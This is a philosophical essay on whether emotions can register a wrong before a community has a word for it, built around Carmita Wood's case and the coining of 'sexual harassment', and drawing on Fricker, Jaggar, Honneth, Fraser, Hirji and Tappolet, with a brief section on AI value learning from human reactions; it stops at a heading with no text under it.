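# Emotion and moral perception ahead of moral vocabulary

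## What does it mean to feel a wrong before there is a name for it?

A person can feel distress or anger at how others treat her, and even feel sure that the treatment is wrong, when nobody around her has a word for it. An *unnamed wrong* is a wrong for which a community has no shared word or concept when someone commits it. Feminist philosophers and social epistemologists, who study how social arrangements affect what people can know, ask what the victims of such wrongs understand and why other people fail to understand them. Moral philosophers and psychologists ask whether emotions such as anger and guilt depend on moral concepts or help to produce them. The answers also matter for artificial intelligence, because some AI systems learn what people value from records of human behavior. The standard philosophical example of an unnamed wrong is the case of Carmita Wood.

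### Carmita Wood at Cornell

Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966, and five years later became the first female administrative assistant there. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts that he would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand in her line of sight and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. She developed chronic pain in her arm, which several doctors failed to relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned in 1974.

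She then applied to New York State for unemployment benefits and had to explain why she had left. In Clanchy's version, taken from the writer Susan Brownmiller's memoir, Wood could not find the words to describe the episodes to the official and said only that her reasons were "personal". The state rejected her claim. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, an April 1975 press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, instead reports that the unemployment service called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling".

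Lin Farley, the first of the three signatories, taught a course on women and work at Cornell. The historian Baker (2005) explains in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that Farley had found little to assign on the subject, so in the autumn of 1974 she had the women in the class talk about their own jobs. They found that each of them had quit or lost at least one job because of how men behaved. When Wood brought her story to Farley, the women realized that they had all been through something similar and had never told anyone. Karen Sauvigné remembered it as "one of those click, aha! moments". They planned a speak-out, a meeting at which women would testify in public about their experience, and coined the term "sexual harassment" while preparing the publicity. On May 4, 1975, in pouring rain, 275 women came, and about twenty of them spoke.

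The philosopher Miranda Fricker later made the case famous as her main example of *hermeneutical*, or interpretive, *injustice*. *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority* defines a culture's hermeneutical resources as the shared meanings its members use to understand their experience and communicate it to others. Some groups have little part in producing those meanings, which then tend to serve them badly. A person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she cannot make an important experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and this exclusion is a significant reason why. Fricker argues that Wood's trouble was unfair because women's exclusion helped to cause it, whereas someone with a disease that medicine has not yet described may find her experience just as hard to put into words, but only through bad luck.

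Fricker also wrote that Wood suffered a "cognitive disablement" that kept her from understanding what had happened to her. That part of Fricker's account has not held up well. Nathan (2022), in *Moral Emotions and Unnamed Wrongs*, reports that Baker later found transcripts of the hearing that followed the rejected claim. At the hearing, Wood described the professor as a "dirty old man" who did not want her to stay in her job. This is crude as a theory, but it identifies his conduct as sexual and connects it with her employment, which is a good part of what the later concept contains. However, as Nathan observes, Wood was describing the acts and intentions of one man, without a term that would cover other men.

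The dates leave some room for doubt. Clanchy places a failed appeal before Wood's approach to Farley, but according to the press release, Wood appealed with help from Farley's program, so she may have talked the matter through with the activists before she testified. Clanchy also argues, independently of the dates, that a woman with no understanding of her experience would probably not have taken it to a feminist consciousness-raising group.

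Wood herself described a different problem, which was not knowing that other women had the same experience. "I thought I was alone," she told the audience, according to the transcript of Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975). Farley made a similar point in her opening remarks, saying that until the group began to look for patterns, she would have blamed such a case on one nasty man.

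### A missing word, a missing concept, or no idea of wrong at all

"She had no name for it" can mean several things, and the Wood case helps to separate them.

People sometimes recognize a kind of wrong and lack only the word for it. Between the moment of recognition at Cornell and the drafting of the publicity, the women around Farley had already grouped their experiences as one kind, and they soon found a label once they needed one. Other people picked up the phrase but showed little sign of grasping the concept. Denise Rush, a union committeewoman at a local factory, testified that on the day activists leafleted the plant, the men on her floor yelled "That's sexual harassment" whenever anybody did anything, and laughed hysterically.

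A missing concept is a greater loss. Philosophers distinguish thin moral concepts, such as "wrong", which only evaluate, from thick ones, such as "cruel", which also describe what they condemn. "Sexual harassment" is a thick concept. Bartlett (2022) writes in *Children and Marginalization* that the women created a concept that both depicted and judged a pattern of male behavior they all knew. Before that, they had the thin concept and some thick ones that fitted badly. Baker's *The Women's Movement against Sexual Harassment* mentions colonial courts that heard charges of "lewd behavior" against the masters of female servants. But lewdness is an offense against decency, and the charge leaves out what the conduct does to a woman who depends on the man for her living. Employers in the first lawsuits of the 1970s spoke of "bad manners". Between 1974 and 1976, five of the six federal district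 courts that issued opinions on the question ruled that the conduct was not sex discrimination, and judges called it personal and isolated.

A person who has no name for a wrong can still make a moral judgment about it, though a vague one. In *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions*, Silva (2021) imagines Raquel, a woman in a society without the concept of sexual harassment. A stranger squeezes her body on a night out and smiles at her. Some of her friends are excited, others jealous. Raquel believes she should feel flattered, and partly does, but she also feels uneasy and angry. Silva holds that her anger is definite enough to bear on the belief that what the man did "was not ok", but not on the belief that he sexually harassed her. Susan Madar described a similar real experience in her testimony at the speak-out, recalling that she felt flattered, insulted and degraded, with "a confused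 anger".

Nathan's main example is a much older one, Aeschylus's play *The Suppliants*, in which the daughters of Danaus flee to Argos to escape a forced marriage. Greek custom did not require a bride's consent, so the king cannot see what wrong they have suffered. The women keep appealing to *dikē*, justice in a broad sense, but they have no concept of the particular wrong. Most victims of unnamed wrongs are probably in the same position.

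The claim that someone could feel a wrong with no concept of wrongness at all is much stronger. It matters to *sentimentalism*, the family of views that explain moral judgments, concepts or properties through emotions. Nathan quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard on a young child who feels outraged when one child hits another and "thereby thinks the hitting wrong". On this account, the child classes the act as wrong by feeling outraged, and needs no theory of outrage to feel it. Wood's case cannot settle whether Gibbard is right. She was an adult who already had a full range of general moral ideas, so the fact that her distress preceded the phrase "sexual harassment" is no evidence that people can feel such distress before they have any moral ideas.

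Bartlett remarks that Fricker wrote as if nobody had the concept. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses marginalized groups that have developed their own interpretive tools, which the wider society does not share. Goetze therefore distinguishes people who cannot understand their experience from people who understand it but cannot communicate it. Nathan finds this distinction too sharp, because people come to understand an experience partly by putting it into words. Some of the early plaintiffs had a related concept to draw on. Three of the six women whose cases led to those district court opinions were Black, and two of these, Paulette Barnes and Diane Williams, worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. Baker argues that their familiarity with racial harassment law helped them see sexual coercion at work as discrimination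 too.

### Emotions, sensations and fit

Wood's arm pain was a bodily sensation. Her treatment at work seems to have caused it, but the pain was not *about* the professor. An emotion, by contrast, has an object. We are angry at someone for something, or afraid of something.

In practice the two occur together and can be hard to tell apart. Connie Korbel waited tables for a restaurant owner who kept making passes at her. She had headaches and felt sick to her stomach before her weekly shifts, though at first she had seen his advances as a game and thought that one "can't blame a guy for trying". Louisa, who was eighteen, served beer to jeering students. She said she did not recognize what was going on and told herself only that the job made her "uptight". Her unease was about the job, but only vaguely. Mary Moon cleaned motel rooms at fifteen, and male guests offered her ten dollars to stay.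 She would blush until the next morning, not really realizing what was happening "but knowing that there was something".

These are memories, some at least ten years old, from women who had just heard Farley explain the pattern. Friedman (1975), in *Speak Out Draws Tears and Anger*, wrote that the speakers were "uncovering feelings they had long since buried". They may have been, but people who learn a new concept can also reinterpret what they once felt. We cannot tell from such testimony which happened.

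An emotion can be right or wrong about something because it has an object. It is *fitting* when it is accurate about that object, so fear fits what is dangerous and anger fits an offense. Fit is separate from whether the emotion is useful or polite. In Silva's example, a friend's whispered joke during an academic talk may be funny, so amusement fits, even though laughing would be inappropriate. The philosopher Alison Jaggar used the term *outlaw emotions* for those incompatible with the dominant perceptions and values of a person's society, and these too may or may not fit. If the man who touched Raquel had been visually impaired and groping his way through the dark, her anger would arguably not fit, even if it defied convention, and it might feel exactly the same to her.

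### Three senses of "ahead"

The claim that feeling runs ahead of vocabulary may mean only that the feeling comes earlier in time. When Wood was 16, the boss at her first waitressing job took her down to see the wine cellar, but she told the speak-out that this was not what he wanted to show her. She was scared to death. She was 44 when the phrase "sexual harassment" appeared in print. The same order can occur across a society's history, when generations of women leave jobs before anyone names the reason.

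A second claim is that emotions explain moral concepts and not the reverse. The fact that an emotion comes first in time does not establish this. People often notice smoke before fire, yet the fire explains the smoke. A woman's anger may likewise come before any words for the offense and still depend on norms about respect or fair dealing that she absorbed long before. Nathan argues that emotions can give victims some awareness of a wrong before they have the concept, but expressly leaves open whether norms or concepts explain why those emotions are appropriate.

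The third claim is that the feeling gives a person some reason to believe a wrong has occurred before she has any other reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the emotion is itself such a reason or only prompts her to look for one. Either way, a feeling is not good evidence of a wrong just because it comes first. Korbel also told of an earlier job in a store, where a customer's wife complained to the manager because her husband had been eyeing Korbel's legs. The manager told Korbel to wear longer skirts or stay home. The wife's discomfort was presumably real and did not come from any theory, but it is poor evidence that Korbel had wronged anyone.

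### Learning morality from what people say

Children, immigrants and anthropologists learn a community's morality in large part from what its members say. A *value learner*, an AI system that infers from human data what people value or what it should aim at, may do the same. It can learn from people's verbal judgments of right and wrong, and also from *reaction data*, which are records of how people respond, including their expressions, tone of voice, physiology, avoidance, complaints and reported discomfort.

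Before the speak-out, a learner in Ithaca would have drawn very different lessons from these two channels. In the verbal record, Wood's reasons for resigning were personal and non-compelling. Lou Edelman was a mail clerk whose boss kept putting his hands on her. Her personnel file held a letter calling her a poor worker, and when she reported him, the personnel office warned her that she would be sued for slander or libel if she told anyone else. A learner that trusted such documents would have accurately understood the town's official morality and concluded that nothing much was wrong.

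The reactions, however, suggest that people could recognize the wrong without having a term for it. They included resignations, a transfer request, headaches and an arm problem that doctors could not treat. At Korbel's restaurant, the bartenders had seen the owner behave this way before, and they would pretend that a car had failed to start so that she had an excuse to get away.

Reactions are hard to read, however. Edelman at first used a joking tone when she told her boss to stop, and he thought she was joking. Madar joked her way out of such situations and often pretended that nothing had happened. Farley said she spent years laughing a lot and hiding her anger. A system that counted smiles would have rated many of these scenes as pleasant, and the only complaint it found in Korbel's store would have been about her skirt.

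Whether people can feel a wrong before they have a concept for it matters to someone learning morality. If they can't, their reactions will add little to what they already say, and the learner can attend to their words. But if people sometimes feel a wrong before they can name it, and that feeling is the first evidence of the wrong, then a morality learned from words alone will have gaps. Those gaps will tend to involve wrongs done to the people who had the least say in shaping the vocabulary.

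## What are outlaw emotions, and does naming them change them?

If people sometimes feel a wrong before they can name it, their feelings must be able to differ from what their community tells them. It is not obvious how, since a community teaches its members what to feel as well as what to say. Jaggar, in *Love and Knowledge* (1989), argues that this training is powerful but incomplete, and that the emotions that escape it can be a source of knowledge. Other philosophers doubt that these emotions are fully formed before anyone describes them. They think a woman who comes to call herself angry has partly created her anger by naming it.

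### How people come to have outlaw emotions

Jaggar begins with a view of emotion that she associates with positivism, the philosophical movement that took natural science as its model of knowledge. She follows the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman in calling it the "Dumb View". On this view, an emotion is just a bodily feeling, such as a pang or a flush, and is not about anything. Jaggar objects that people interpret the same bodily feeling as different emotions in different settings. She cites a psychology experiment in which people injected with adrenalin attributed to themselves whichever emotion suited their situation. She adds that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, which would make no sense if emotions were conscious sensations. Emotions also outlast sensations, since someone can remain saddened by an event while laughing at something else.

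An emotion must therefore include a judgment. A restless mother is anxious about her daughter's lateness rather than excited about the evening's performance because of what she is thinking. But Jaggar thinks most theories that emphasize judgment mistakenly treat thought and feeling as separate parts. If only the thought had an object, the feeling itself could not be appropriate or inappropriate.

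Judgments need concepts, and people get their concepts from their society. Nobody could feel betrayed in a society without norms about fidelity. Jaggar also cites research on the Ilongot, a people of the Philippines, who apparently experience anger as something that exists between people rather than as a private force that may explode. A person may even receive payment for it. She concludes that a society's language and concepts both make emotions possible and limit them.

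This gives dominant groups considerable influence over how everyone feels. People who describe themselves as angry already see themselves as victims of a broken norm, and in a hierarchical society the norms tend to serve the people at the top. Children absorb those norms as they learn the words for emotions. Jaggar thinks the resulting emotional responses are ingrained enough to resist argument, so women as well as men are likely to feel contempt for women. People then mistake these responses for human nature, which limits their capacity for outrage.

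However, people do not always feel what convention prescribes. Some resent welfare payments or hand-me-downs rather than feeling grateful for them, and some are revolted by ways of treating children or animals that everyone around them accepts. Jaggar calls these outlaw emotions. They need not be noble, and her examples also include attraction to forbidden kinds of sex and satisfaction when leaders make fools of themselves.

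Jaggar expects to find outlaw emotions most often among subordinated people, who bear a disproportionate burden in keeping things as they are. A person of color who hears a racist joke, for example, is more likely to feel angry than amused. Jaggar says that such people's social situation makes them unable to feel the prescribed emotion. This explains the lack of amusement but not the anger, since the listener learned about anger from the same society that expects him to laugh. A likely explanation is that societies apply their norms unevenly. Nearly everyone learns that an insult is a reason for anger, and the listener applies that lesson to a joke that the teller treats as an exception. Jaggar does not say this, but it fits her examples, and it means that people can form outlaw emotions by applying conventional norms.

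Someone who experiences an outlaw emotion alone may be unable to name it and may doubt her own sanity. Jaggar describes women who come to believe that they are "emotionally disturbed" and that their fear of sexual innuendo is prudery or paranoia. Other people may encourage them to think so, because Western culture associates reason with dominant groups and emotion with subordinate ones. The more forcefully a subordinated person complains, the more emotional she seems, and the easier she is to dismiss. But if others share or validate her emotion, together they have the basis for a subculture with its own perceptions, norms and values. Carmita Wood told the Ithaca speak-out that she had thought she was alone, and the "click" that Karen Sauvigné remembered came when a group of women found that they were not alone.

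Jaggar gives outlaw emotions two roles in the growth of knowledge, one of which is to motivate inquiry. A woman who stays angry about something has a reason to look into it that a contented observer lacks, and her anger helps determine which questions she asks. Positivists could accept this much, because they allowed emotions to suggest hypotheses as long as impersonal testing then removed any bias. Jaggar replies that replication removes only the biases peculiar to individual investigators and leaves those they all share, such as the contempt for people of color that she finds in nineteenth-century anthropology.

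In their other, more ambitious role, outlaw emotions may provide "the first indications that something is wrong" with the accepted description of the facts. A woman is irritable, disgusted or afraid and cannot say why. When she reflects, she may become conscious of what Jaggar calls a "gut-level" awareness that she is in a situation of coercion, cruelty, injustice or danger.

### Which comes first, the concept or the feeling?

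These parts of the theory are in tension. If emotions need concepts, and a society limits the concepts its members have, it is hard to see how an emotion could be the first sign of something those concepts leave out.

Some of the conflict disappears on a closer reading. Jaggar writes that outlaw emotions may come before *conscious recognition*, but this doesn't mean they come before concepts. Any adult has the concepts of coercion, cruelty, injustice and danger. A woman could apply one of them to her situation without realizing it and feel afraid as a result. Jaggar already accepts that people can have emotions they are unaware of, so she can hardly object to the idea that they make judgments in the same way.

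That reading works less well for unnamed wrongs, where the person lacks the concept that would fit. One of Jaggar's examples suggests what she would say about them. She writes that a woman's anger becomes feminist anger when the woman perceives the "persistent importuning" she endures as one instance of a widespread pattern of sexual harassment. The concept of harassment becomes part of her anger late, along with the theory. Before that, she is angry at a man for being a pest or for insulting her, much as Silva's Raquel could feel that what the stranger did was not ok.

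Jaggar answers that outlaw emotions and social criticism depend on each other, a relation she calls "dialectical". Without some of these emotions, people would not learn to criticize their society, but nobody has such emotions without already having the beginnings of a critical view. New theory then produces new emotions, which prompt new observations. She describes this process as an upward spiral.

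If nobody could have an outlaw emotion without a critical view of society, and nobody could develop such a view without an outlaw emotion, neither would ever begin. The qualifications in Jaggar's statement avoid this circle, provided that the beginnings can be very small. Wood's thought that the professor was a dirty old man would be enough, and she needed no theory of women's work to think it. Her distress led her to Farley's group, the group worked out a theory, and that changed what there was to be angry about.

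This is a convincing account of how movements grow. It is less satisfying as an account of knowledge, because a group can also become more and more mistaken as each new grievance seems to confirm the theory that prompted it. Jaggar accepts that outlaw emotions can mislead, and proposes to sort them by whether they suit a society in which everyone thrives.

Friedrich (2024), in *The Bellwether of Oppression*, offers a different starting point for the spiral. He argues that anger need not have moral content. It arises when something blocks a person's aims and she perceives a chance to force the obstacle aside. His simplest example is rage at a vending machine that keeps both the money and the snack. The machine has wronged nobody, but the customer sees that pressing the button is useless and that a kick might work. Such anger can come before any concept of a wrong, since toddlers and animals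 feel it too. But a person can learn from it only that things cannot go on as they are, not whether she or the world ought to change. Friedrich points out that people also get angry when they lose unfair privileges.

He objects that anger can't reveal anything new on theories that treat it as a moral response. If anger responds to violations of norms that the angry person already holds, he argues, it may draw attention to wrongdoing but adds nothing to what those norms imply. This seems too strong. Someone may firmly believe that people should not humiliate each other, and learn only from her own anger that the nickname her colleagues use for her is humiliating. Such anger cannot supply a new kind of norm, but that may not matter for many unnamed wrongs. Wood, for example, needed a new concept to express her complaint, but probably not a new moral norm.

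Friedrich also argues that people are always interpreting their emotions, anger included, and that their interpretation depends partly on what they can do about what they feel. He cites research on gig workers in which anger was associated with political mobilization and support for unions only when the workers also communicated more with one another. A worker with no prospect of organizing, he suggests, is more likely to blame bad customers or an unfair boss than an exploitative economy. The research provides evidence about who mobilized, but little about how their anger felt. But if Friedrich is right, the company that Jaggar's isolated woman finds changes her emotion as well as letting her express it.

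### Discovering anger and making it

Scheman (1980) made a bolder claim of this kind before Jaggar, in *Anger and the politics of naming*. She describes a woman who comes to call herself angry in a consciousness-raising group, and treats the anger as something the group both creates and discovers.

The group may have changed what the woman felt, as well as helping her notice it. Suppose that before she joined, she snapped at her family, cried without knowing why, and reproached herself afterward, but did not blame anyone else or think that anyone owed her an apology. Blaming people is a large part of being angry at them, so she may not have been fully angry yet. Friedman saw the Ithaca speak-out as a discovery of existing anger, and wrote that the women were "uncovering" buried feelings.

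Two of Jaggar's arguments against the Dumb View make the difficulty worse. If emotions outlast sensations because they are partly dispositions to think and act, then a woman who was disposed to apologize was at least not angry in the way she is now. And if the subjects in the adrenalin experiment got their emotions partly from their situation, the same could be true of the women in a consciousness-raising group.

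Naming an emotion is political because other people influence which name it gets. In *Emotional Injustice*, Pismenny, Eickers and Prinz (2024) describe how people attribute a woman's irritation to her menstrual cycle, or dismiss her anger because women are supposedly emotional, a point for which they cite Scheman. When a family treats a mother's outbursts as moodiness, it gives her no reason to ask what they are about. She gets a reason if a group calls them anger, which also implies that the answer might reflect well on her.

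Elsewhere in their article, though, Pismenny and colleagues write as if the feeling were complete before the label. They use the term "emotion inarticulation" for cases in which people lack concepts for what they feel, and suggest that someone without the concept of depression might mistake its symptoms for bodily aches. On this description, the depression is already there and the person has misidentified it. Explaining Wood's arm pain in the same way would assume that she had a definite emotion to misidentify, which Scheman questions.

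The philosopher Charles Taylor argues more generally that descriptions change feelings. In *Self-interpreting animals*, an essay in print since the 1980s, Taylor (2012) holds that how people interpret themselves is part of what they are. An emotion such as shame involves a sense of how a situation matters to the person who feels it. Describing the shame requires saying what seems shameful, which depends on what the person cares about and how she understands herself. If she finds better words for what she cares about, the situation comes to matter to her in a different way, so the feeling changes too. For example, a man might think he has merely grown tired of a successful friend, then admit to himself that he is envious. The admission changes what he feels, and he may well feel shame that he didn't feel before.

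Taylor thinks people can be wrong about what they feel. In an earlier essay, *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he writes that becoming lucid about oneself "changes the object known", but he also insists that self-delusion or bad faith can keep people from becoming lucid. If the woman in the group can be wrong about her feeling, then it must already have a character that rules out some descriptions, presumably including "grateful". But she might have accepted several others. A priest might have helped her see the same unease as guilt, or a doctor might have called it depression, and she might then have lived and felt accordingly. Perhaps her original state was definite enough to rule out gratitude but not definite enough to count as anger.

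Jaggar's essay also contains evidence that redescribing an emotion does not always change it. She observes that feminists who have consciously rejected the need for male approval may still be anxious for it. Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists despite conflicting with the person's considered judgment. These women had the vocabulary to redescribe their anxiety, but it persisted. Some psychologists hold that people build every emotion out of learned concepts. If so, old concepts must still shape people's emotions long after they have rejected those concepts. Jaggar thinks that recalcitrant emotions probably show how deeply the dominant culture has formed people, but that they may sometimes expose something superficial in the new theory they have adopted.

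### Felt injustice and public vocabulary

Social theorists have had much the same argument about injustice. They disagree over whether criticism of a society can begin with what people suffer or only with what they can say about it.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth has a theory of recognition, which people need as loved individuals, as holders of equal rights and as members of society with something of value to contribute. Lobb's *Prediscursive Epistemic Injury* (2018) explains that Honneth assumes a theorist can work out positive moral norms from the negative emotions people feel when others disrespect them. Friedrich quotes him as calling such emotions "symptoms" from which a person can realize that others are denying her recognition. According to Alexander and Lara's *Honneth's New Critical Theory of Recognition*, he also complains that social theorists have focused on people's interests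 and neglected their moral feelings, although a group may come to have a common interest only because its members already share a moral experience. *Recognition and resistance* says he sees social struggle as an attempt to realize norms that groups acquire through repeated experience of injustice. On this account, people acquire the norms through suffering, whereas Jaggar holds that they absorb most of their norms from society before they suffer anything.

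The political theorist Judith Shklar made the related argument in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that philosophers had concentrated on defining justice and paid too little attention to victims' sense of injustice. *Sinn für Ungerechtigkeit*, a German article whose title means "sense of injustice", applies her idea to wrongs that victims lack the concepts to describe. It argues that people identify and criticize such wrongs by relying on feeling rather than on established moral values.

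A private feeling does not obviously support a claim on everyone else, and the article uses the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's reading of Kant to try to connect the two. On this reading, every act of communication creates a silence that calls for expression, and the feeling behind resistance is that silenced voices ought to be heard. That is a good reason to listen to people, but it does not help the listener tell whether the silence conceals a wrong, or what that wrong is.

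Fraser and Honneth (2003), in *Redistribution or Recognition?*, argue about the starting point. Honneth opens his case with the "phenomenology", or lived character, of experiences of injustice. Nancy Fraser, an American critical theorist, accuses him of reducing political sociology to moral psychology. She argues that no suffering is free of public vocabulary, because people use ideas about fairness already in circulation to tell injustice from bad luck. In her view, a theorist who claims to have found untouched suffering has overlooked the words that shaped it. Fraser also doubts that all discontent concerns recognition, and Friedrich agrees with her that people get angry about exploitation as well as disrespect. Fraser would rather begin with the claims that social movements make in public, where other people can challenge them.

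Honneth worries that this proposal would lead theorists to miss people who have not attracted public attention, because a movement becomes visible only after it has attracted some. Lovell (2007), in *Nancy Fraser's Integrated Theory of Justice*, notes that Honneth's main sociological support in the exchange is a study of social suffering by Pierre Bourdieu and a team of researchers.

The events at Cornell support each of them in part. A theorist who surveyed the public claims of social movements in 1973 would have found nothing called sexual harassment, while one who interviewed Wood might have learned that something was badly wrong. But Wood would have had to answer in words, and those she is on record as using, "personal" on one occasion and "dirty old man" on another, are stock phrases with stock attitudes attached. Her suffering was already tied to a public vocabulary, though a poor one.

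Lobb thinks philosophers in this area pay too much attention to speech, and she criticizes Fricker for treating a knower as someone who can tell others what she knows. People also know things they never put into words, especially about their relationships, through gestures and bodily cues. Connie Korbel, the waitress who felt sick before her weekly shifts, may have known something in this way. But she would have had to decide what the sickness meant before she could do more about it than stay away from the restaurant.

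Honneth and Fraser are close on how resistance begins. Honneth grants, in a passage Friedrich quotes, that an experience of disrespect can motivate political resistance only if a social movement offers the means to articulate it. The vocabulary Fraser has in mind need not belong to the powerful. La Vie des idées (2015) describes her idea of "subaltern counterpublics", spaces where subordinated groups can regroup and prepare to agitate among wider publics. Farley's class was such a space, and Jaggar expects shared outlaw emotions to create others.

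### Anger at not being understood

People can also be angry that others fail to understand a wrong. Hirji (2022), in *Outrage and the Bounds of Empathy*, calls this *outrage anger* and distinguishes it from two more familiar attitudes. Reform anger is directed at the offender, and the angry person demands that he acknowledge the offense and make up for it. A person who hates the offender aims to get rid of him. Outrage anger is directed at a state of affairs in which the dominant moral community cannot see the offense for what it is.

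The distinction comes from the philosopher María Lugones, who wrote of different "worlds of sense", roughly, shared ways of understanding things. Hirji illustrates it with a woman who complains that a co-worker is sexually harassing her. Her boss may answer that she has mistaken friendliness for a sexual advance. He disagrees with her, but her complaint makes sense to him because he accepts that harassment would be wrong. In another workplace, people might treat her as crazy for minding at all. There she has little to gain by explaining herself and may harm herself by trying, since she would have to argue from assumptions under which her complaint makes no sense.

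Hirji's main case is Chanel Miller, whom Brock Turner sexually assaulted at Stanford University in January 2015 while she was unconscious. At first Miller hoped Turner would understand what he had done and reform. Her memoir describes how this changed when she watched her sister testify and saw that the defense was trying to blame Miller for the assault. She stopped trying to reach Turner and wrote a victim statement that rejected his version of events and ended by addressing other victims. Turner served ninety days of a six-month sentence.

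The wrong already had a name, and the court convicted Turner of it. Hirji argues that people nevertheless misunderstood what had happened because they considered it apart from the unequal power of men and women. The judge read out a letter in which a friend of Turner's contrasted him with a man who kidnaps a woman on the way to her car. "That is a rapist," the friend wrote. A community can therefore have a word for a wrong, and even a law against it, and still fail to recognize an ordinary instance. Having the phrase also did not ensure that the factory workers who yelled "That's sexual harassment" at everything understood it.

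Outrage anger also differs from the puzzled irritability that Jaggar describes. A person can hardly be angry that others misunderstand an offense unless she has some understanding of it herself. According to Hirji, outrage anger protects that understanding. To empathize with Turner, Miller had to imagine the events from his point of view, in which she seemed cruel and partly to blame. The more she did so, the less she could hold on to what she knew. Her anger kept her from taking up his perspective, much as a weak-willed person might resolve to avoid social media all day so as not to keep reconsidering whether to look. Hirji calls this anger Miller's "only real path" to trusting her own view of the world.

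The protection works equally well for people who are mistaken. Hirji's example is the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, whose outrage rested on the false belief that the 2020 election had been stolen. She also cites research in which anger made people less sensitive to mitigating evidence and more inclined to punish. In Miller's case the facts were clear from other sources, including two cyclists who had caught Turner in the act. When the feeling is the main evidence, as it often is with an unnamed wrong, a person who ignores the other side also loses a chance to find out that she is mistaken.

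### What each side has to concede

Those who think feeling comes before moral vocabulary have to give up the idea that outlaw emotions originate outside society. An adult's anger draws on ideas about insult, fairness and respect that she learned from the people around her, even when she turns those ideas against them. Those who put feeling first also have to be careful with testimony. A woman who says, after months in a consciousness-raising group, that she was angry all along may be reinterpreting her past using what she learned there.

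Those who put naming first have to accept that a name can fail. Taylor does, since he thinks people can deceive themselves about what they feel. It is harder for this side to explain why anyone looks for a new name. In Susan Brownmiller's memoir, Sauvigné recalls that the Ithaca group had been using "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before they settled on "sexual harassment", and that none of the earlier terms seemed quite right. If the available words had fully determined what the women felt, they would have had no reason to be dissatisfied with them.

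## Can an emotion be about a wrong that the person has no concept of?

The Ithaca group was dissatisfied with the terms "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", which suggests that they had some grasp of what they were trying to name before they found a name for it. Their feelings could have given them that grasp only if a feeling can be about something the person has no concept of.

In one sense it obviously can. Raquel is angry that a stranger squeezed her body. What he did was sexual harassment, so her anger is about an instance of harassment whether or not she has the concept, just as a hiker can fear an adder without being able to tell snakes apart. It is harder to say whether her anger presents the act to her as a wrong, or as a particular kind of wrong. Philosophers address this by asking whether emotions have *nonconceptual content*, which is content a mental state can have even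 if the person lacks the concepts used to describe it.

### Seeing turquoise without the concept

In *Emotions Inside Out*, Tappolet explains the idea with a turquoise lake. Someone who sees the lake and someone who judges that it is turquoise both represent it as having the same color, and the experience is accurate exactly when the judgment is true. Making the judgment requires the concept of turquoise, but a child who lacks the concept can still see the color.

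Tappolet takes a concept to be a part of a thought that plays a role in inference. Someone who thinks that this cat is black and that this crow is black can conclude that at least two animals are black, because the concept *black* occurs in both thoughts and in the conclusion. Concepts must also satisfy what the philosopher Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to recombine them. Someone who can think that the cat is black and that the lake is cold can also think that the cat is cold and that the lake is black.

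On this view, having a concept takes more than being able to react to something. Tappolet mentions the philosopher John Deigh's distinction between being *sensible* of a property (being able to detect it) and having the concept of it (being able to think of various objects as having it). A woman could be sensible of a kind of mistreatment for years without being able to reason about it.

### Degrees of fear and kinds of wrong

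Tappolet takes most of her arguments from an older debate about perception. People can tell apart far more shades of color than they have color concepts for. She argues that they can likewise feel many more degrees of fearsomeness than they can capture in thought, even with concepts such as *scary* and *horrible*.

A related argument is that emotions are *analogue*, meaning they vary continuously with what they represent. Fear grows with the apparent danger, so intense fear suits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. It also has no units, whereas concepts are discrete. Silva points out in *The Ineffable as Radical* that the belief that a dog is dangerous involves the same concept whether the danger is great or small, while fear of the dog also registers how severe the threat is and whether one could escape it.

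The philosopher Jacob Beck uses experiments on pigeons to argue that analogue states lack concepts. Pigeons seem able to represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 38 are fewer than 47. But they reliably distinguish two numbers only when the smaller is at most nine-tenths of the larger, so they cannot tell 38 from 40. A pigeon can therefore represent 38, 40 and *fewer than*, but cannot combine them into the thought that 38 is fewer than 40, which violates the Generality Constraint. Tappolet imagines a similar case in which one smelly cheese is disgusting to degree 38, another to degree 40, and an overripe Époisses to degree 50. A person might feel that each of the milder cheeses is less disgusting than the Époisses, yet feel no difference between the milder two.

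Tappolet has no experiment to confirm this, and notes the difficulty that disgustingness does not correspond to anything measurable. The pigeons may instead have failed because they represent both numbers as roughly forty, and so never had separate representations of 38 and 40 to combine.

Even if these arguments succeed, they do not help much with unnamed wrongs, because they concern differences of degree. A person who fears one bull more than another already knows that both are frightening. Raquel needs to learn what kind of thing happened to her, and a finer sense of how bad it was would not tell her that.

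Silva suggests a way emotions could differ in more than strength. Cognitive scientists map visual experiences along several dimensions at once, such as color, shape, size and location. They might map emotions too, along dimensions such as pleasantness, arousal, novelty, the person's ability to cope and whether the event helps or hinders her goals. But none of these dimensions concerns consent or dependence on an employer. A waitress whose boss gropes her and a waitress whose boss keeps cutting her hours out of spite might feel much the same on all of them.

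Tappolet's argument from learning bears more directly on new concepts. People plausibly acquire concepts such as *disgusting* and *admirable* from their own disgust and admiration, while learning when those reactions mislead them. They could not do so if feeling disgust already required the concept of the disgusting. This is convincing for concepts closely tied to a single emotion, but sexual harassment is not such a concept. The speakers in Ithaca described fear, anger, embarrassment and headaches, and women arrived at the concept by comparing stories as well as feelings. The argument also shows only that a person's early feelings did not involve the concept she later learned, and they may have involved many others.

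Tappolet also appeals to recalcitrant emotions. A person can fear a tiny spider that she knows to be harmless, much as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. One explanation is that the fear represents the spider without using concepts, and so does not contradict what she believes. But people sometimes hold conflicting beliefs, so the fear's persistence shows only that it is independent of her considered judgment, not that it does without concepts.

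### Why indignation is harder than fear

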